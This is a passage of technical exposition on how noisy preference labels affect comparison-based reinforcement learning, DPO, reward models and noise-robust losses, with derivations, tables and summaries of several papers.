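If errors come only from sampling, using a fixed number of rollouts to label more pairs can be slightly better than using them to label fewer pairs more accurately. With the gaps in the earlier table, 4,000 pairs with eight rollouts per response give a signal-to-noise ratio about 13% higher than 1,000 pairs with 32. However, the extra pairs require more candidate responses, and the advantage disappears when a bias causes the errors.

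### When errors gather near ties

Sampling errors mostly misorder pairs of responses whose true success rates are close. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) analyses this kind of noise for reinforcement learning that uses only comparisons. A model makes several attempts from the same starting point, and a judge compares what happened in each attempt from a given moment onwards. The credit for an action is its average result against the other attempts, counting +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Training then makes actions with positive credit more likely.

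Yu's proposition on noise covers three cases:

- If every label flips with probability ε, the expected update shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε.
- If the flip probability q(|Δ|) stays below one half and never rises with the gap, the expected label is sign(Δ)(1 − 2q(|Δ|)). Clear comparisons keep almost their full weight, and near-ties lose much of theirs.
- If the judge sometimes picks whichever attempt it reads first, the added error has no effect on average, provided that the reading order does not depend on the actions.

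The paper's summary overstates the result by describing the expected update as unchanged in the last two cases. Near-tie errors change the weight of each comparison, so the update changes. A better action still gets higher expected credit when outcomes are deterministic and each attempt consists of one action. A judge that picks by position in a share of cases loses the true comparison in those cases, so the signal shrinks by that share.

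Yu tested the prediction on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with about a quarter of the labels wrong in each noisy condition. The average final score was 262 with clean labels, 258 with errors near ties, 250 with position bias and 70 with independent flips. Halving the signal can therefore hurt training in practice, even though its expected direction is still right. Adding a critic, which predicts each comparison from the two situations and subtracts the prediction, brought the score back up to 259. On another task, Acrobot, the version with the critic did worse under position bias than under independent flips, although the uncertainty was large.

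Errors near ties can still do damage when nearly every comparison is a near-tie. In another experiment, a language model judged the landings. It agreed with the true order of nearly equal crashes only 53% of the time, and almost all comparisons early in training were between such crashes. Policies trained on its judgments landed in 27% of episodes, compared with 92% for policies trained on comparisons from the true objective. Developers who create preference labels face a similar situation on problems so hard that almost every rollout fails.

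When outcomes are random, Yu's update favours the action that wins more often, which need not be the one with the higher average reward. This problem does not arise for two rollouts scored 0 or 1, because A's chance of winning minus its chance of losing is p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q, the difference between their average rewards.

### Why the result does not carry over to DPO

In Yu's method the update is proportional to the label, which is why the average label determines the average update. The DPO loss is curved. Let m be the implicit reward of the truly better response minus that of the worse one. A correct label pushes m up with strength 1 − σ(m), and a wrong label pushes it down with strength σ(m). With error rate ε, the average push is

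$$(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)-\varepsilon\,\sigma(m)=(1-\varepsilon)-\sigma(m).$$

| Lead m of the better response | Push with clean labels | Average push with 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 |

The ratio of the two pushes starts at 0.6, which is exactly the factor 1 − 2ε, and then falls during training. Once the model separates the responses by 1.39, each wrong label pushes four times as hard as a correct one, so the fifth of the labels that are wrong cancel out the rest. Beyond that point, the average push shrinks the separation. The model still ranks the responses correctly at the balance point, so a model that could set the separation for every pair independently, and saw many fresh labels for each, would learn the right order.

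Real DPO training departs from that ideal in two ways. First, it reuses a fixed set of pairs, most with a single label, and a large model may memorise a wrong label. Yu's analysis instead assumes fresh comparisons between attempts by the current model. Second, the model uses the same parameters for all pairs, so an error on one pair shifts the others. The result therefore depends on which pairs have noisy labels and how often each kind of pair appears.

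### What a reward model can recover

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proves a theorem about order consistency, the share of pairs that a learned reward puts in the true order. It assumes that labels are right at least half the time and become more accurate as the gap grows. If the model agrees with the noisy labels on at least a share 1 − δη of pairs, with η below 0.15, and if label accuracy is at least η + √(1 − 3η + η²) on all but a share κ of pairs, then

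$$\text{order consistency}\;\ge\;1-4\eta-\kappa-\delta.$$

With η = δ = κ = 0.05, the theorem requires the model to agree with 99.75% of the labels, and the guarantee is 70%. If label errors are independent, no model can agree with the labels more often than they are right, so at least 99.75% of the labels must be correct. A model misorders a pair only if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong, so under these conditions it misorders at most 0.5% of pairs, which is a better result than the theorem gives. The theorem is true, but it does not cover rollout labels with an error rate of 10% or 30%.

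For such labels, a different calculation is more useful. Suppose that every label is right with probability ξ, independently of the model's mistakes, and that the model agrees with a share a of fresh labels. Its true accuracy is then

$$\frac{a-(1-\xi)}{2\xi-1}.$$

If 80% of the labels are correct and the model agrees with 74% of them, the model orders 90% of pairs correctly, assuming its errors are independent of the label errors. A developer who read the 74% as the model's accuracy would underestimate it. If the model has learned the same bias as the labels, the errors are not independent and this calculation overestimates the model's accuracy.

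The paper tested realistic amounts of noise, with overall error rates from 5% to 38%. A trusted reward model labeled the comparisons in place of people, with errors concentrated near ties. At each error rate, the paper trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons and used them to pick the best of 500 responses. The Bradley–Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. At higher rates, performance fell less with an ordinary classifier trained to predict from each response alone whether it won. This is evidence that a reward model can learn a useful order from labels as noisy as those from eight rollouts, but it doesn't show that DPO can.

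### How much noise preference training tolerates

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study DPO and related losses directly. They measure error as the share of new pairs for which the trained model's implicit reward is higher for the wrong response. Their analysis covers a limited number of training steps, during which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value.

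The theorem describes a simple task. The model represents each prompt as a vector of d numbers. There are two groups of prompts, and each group's vectors cluster around its own direction. One group should receive a certain one-token response and the other group the opposite response. A number γ measures how tightly the vectors cluster, and N is the number of training examples. If the two directions are far enough apart and

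$$\varepsilon\le\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

then, with high probability, the share of misordered pairs is at most a constant times

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right).$$

With d = 512, this last expression is about 0.00004 at γ = 0.5, but 0.47 at γ = 0.125, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The amount of data the theorem requires, N, grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors, so raising the noise rate ε from 10% to 40% multiplies the requirement by 16. As ε approaches one half, the expected error rises almost linearly towards 50%.

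Im and Li prove a similar result for labels drawn with probability σ(reward difference/ω), where a larger ω means more uncertainty. These labels are wrong more often near ties, which makes them closer to rollout noise. Im and Li also expect the theorem to hold when the error rate varies between examples, if the average rate is used. That can be right only if the variation is unrelated to what the model learns from, as the stock-phrase example shows.

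In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on statements that express a certain attitude or its opposite, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped. Accuracy held up under more flipped labels for a behaviour whose two kinds of statement lay far apart in the model's representation (a distance of 18.3) than for one whose statements lay close together (5.1). An instruction-tuned version of the model placed the two kinds of statement further apart for both behaviours and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model placed them closer together and tolerated less. In these tasks, the model has to recognise one attitude across many prompts, whereas two candidate steps in a proof may differ in ways that few other pairs share, so label errors have less chance to cancel.

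### Losses that correct for wrong labels

The curvature of the DPO loss is what breaks the simple scaling by 1 − 2ε, and a different loss can restore it. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant C for every z, where z is the margin by which the model favours the labelled winner. A flipped label replaces ℓ(z) with ℓ(−z) = C − ℓ(z), so the expected loss becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\big(C-\ell(z)\big)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon C.$$

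Noise scales the loss down and adds a constant, and neither changes where the minimum is. The developer doesn't need to know the noise rate ε, only that it is below one half and the same for all pairs. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), behaves this way. It flattens out when the model strongly disagrees with a label, so that label has little effect on training, whereas in DPO such a label has the most effect.

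*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* builds a training method on this identity. The paper's guarantee of a correct ranking in the limit covers symmetric losses, and it implies that the trained model earns a higher average true reward than the reference model. With a symmetric loss, the method recovers the order of the rewards but not their size.

The paper compared the methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 20,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. This table gives the win rates against reference responses on one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

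| Method | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid loss | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

Flipping 40% of the labels reduced performance about half as much with the sigmoid loss as with DPO. The sigmoid loss already led by 3 points before any labels were flipped, so only part of its 5.2-point lead at 40% comes from resisting the added noise. The initial lead may be due to errors in the original labels, or the loss may suit this task for another reason.

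rDPO, an earlier method, keeps the DPO loss and removes the bias that the flips cause. If ℓ is the ordinary loss, the corrected one is

$$\tilde\ell(z)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaging over correct and flipped labels cancels the terms in ℓ(−z) and leaves exactly ℓ(z). The correction requires a value for ε, and the effect of a wrong value depends on whether it is too low or too high. If the true rate is 30% and the developer enters 20%, training proceeds as if 16.7% of labels were still wrong. If the true rate is 10% and the developer enters 20%, the average loss has no minimum, and training can keep pushing responses apart forever. Even with the right value, the correction made no visible difference in the table, probably partly because at z = 0, where training starts, it only scales up DPO's gradient, which is equivalent to taking a larger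 step.

In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce UDPO, another DPO loss with a mathematical correction for noise. They train on noisy data without clean labels, prove that the loss tolerates noise, and report better results than earlier methods on several datasets.

A correction can work without clean labels, but it needs the error rate to reproduce the ordinary DPO loss ℓ(z) on average. Suppose one fixed loss did this at two different error rates. Since flipping a label replaces z with −z, the average could equal ℓ(z) at both rates only if the fixed loss had the same value at z and −z. Then ℓ(z) would equal ℓ(−z), and the DPO loss would be the same whichever response was labeled the winner, which is false. A method must therefore be given the error rate, estimate it, or aim for a weaker result, such as recovering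 only the order, as symmetric losses do.

The error rate of rollout labels varies from pair to pair, so correcting every pair with the dataset average of 28.5% gives near-ties too little correction and clear pairs too much. A symmetric loss works better because it gives each pair the weight 1 − 2ε(Δ), which is positive whenever the label is more likely right than wrong. Neither method fixes a pair that a biased verifier usually reverses. With a symmetric loss, that pair has a negative weight, so training teaches the model the wrong order.

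### Correct labels and a wrongly ordered model

Removing every wrong label would not guarantee that the trained model ranks responses correctly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured low ranking accuracy in 2024, which is partly due to the reference model's initial preferences. Later work found a separate cause that remains even if the reference model has no preferences.

The derivation of DPO assumes that a model can represent every possible set of response probabilities. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study what happens when it cannot. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses, so only some implicit rewards are within its reach. They prove that, with unlimited labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, DPO picks from this reachable set the reward

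$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{ij}(r^*)\,\|\,p_{ij}(r)\big).$$

Here r* is the true reward, p_ij(r) is the probability that response i beats response j under reward r, n_ij is the number of comparisons between them, and d_KL measures how far apart two probabilities are. If the true reward is reachable, DPO finds it. Otherwise, DPO learns an approximation influenced most by the pairs that appear most often in the data.

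The example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is best. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. θ starts at zero, so all three are equally likely. Nearly all the data compares the first response with the third. The first is truly better, so training raises θ, which makes the first response more likely. Raising θ also makes the second response less likely, even though it is the best.

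The paper states the result for large β, but the example has an exact solution at β = 1. The table shows the trained probabilities for two mixes of comparisons. In one, 98% of comparisons are between the first and third responses, and each of the other two pairs makes up 1%. In the other, all three pairs are equally common.

| Comparisons | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
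| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| 98% first against third | 64% | 10% | 26% | 1.85 |
| All kinds equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |

These labels include the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model. If the better response won every comparison, the unbalanced data would push the best response down even further, to 0.1%. Balanced data puts the best response on top, but the trained model then ranks the worst response above the first response. No value of θ orders all three responses correctly.

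The two-stage method that DPO replaced would do better here, because its separate reward model can represent all three rewards. At θ = 0, the average reward falls by one third for each unit increase in θ, so the two-stage method lowers θ and favours the best response. To bring DPO closer to the two-stage result, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that it can represent rewards the model cannot. They report that AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

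The example shows that this failure is possible, but not how common it is in models with billions of parameters, which are far more flexible than a model with a single θ. It still matters for how a developer should choose pairs, because a margin filter changes how often each kind of comparison appears. The filter can therefore change the order that the model learns even when every label it removes is correct.
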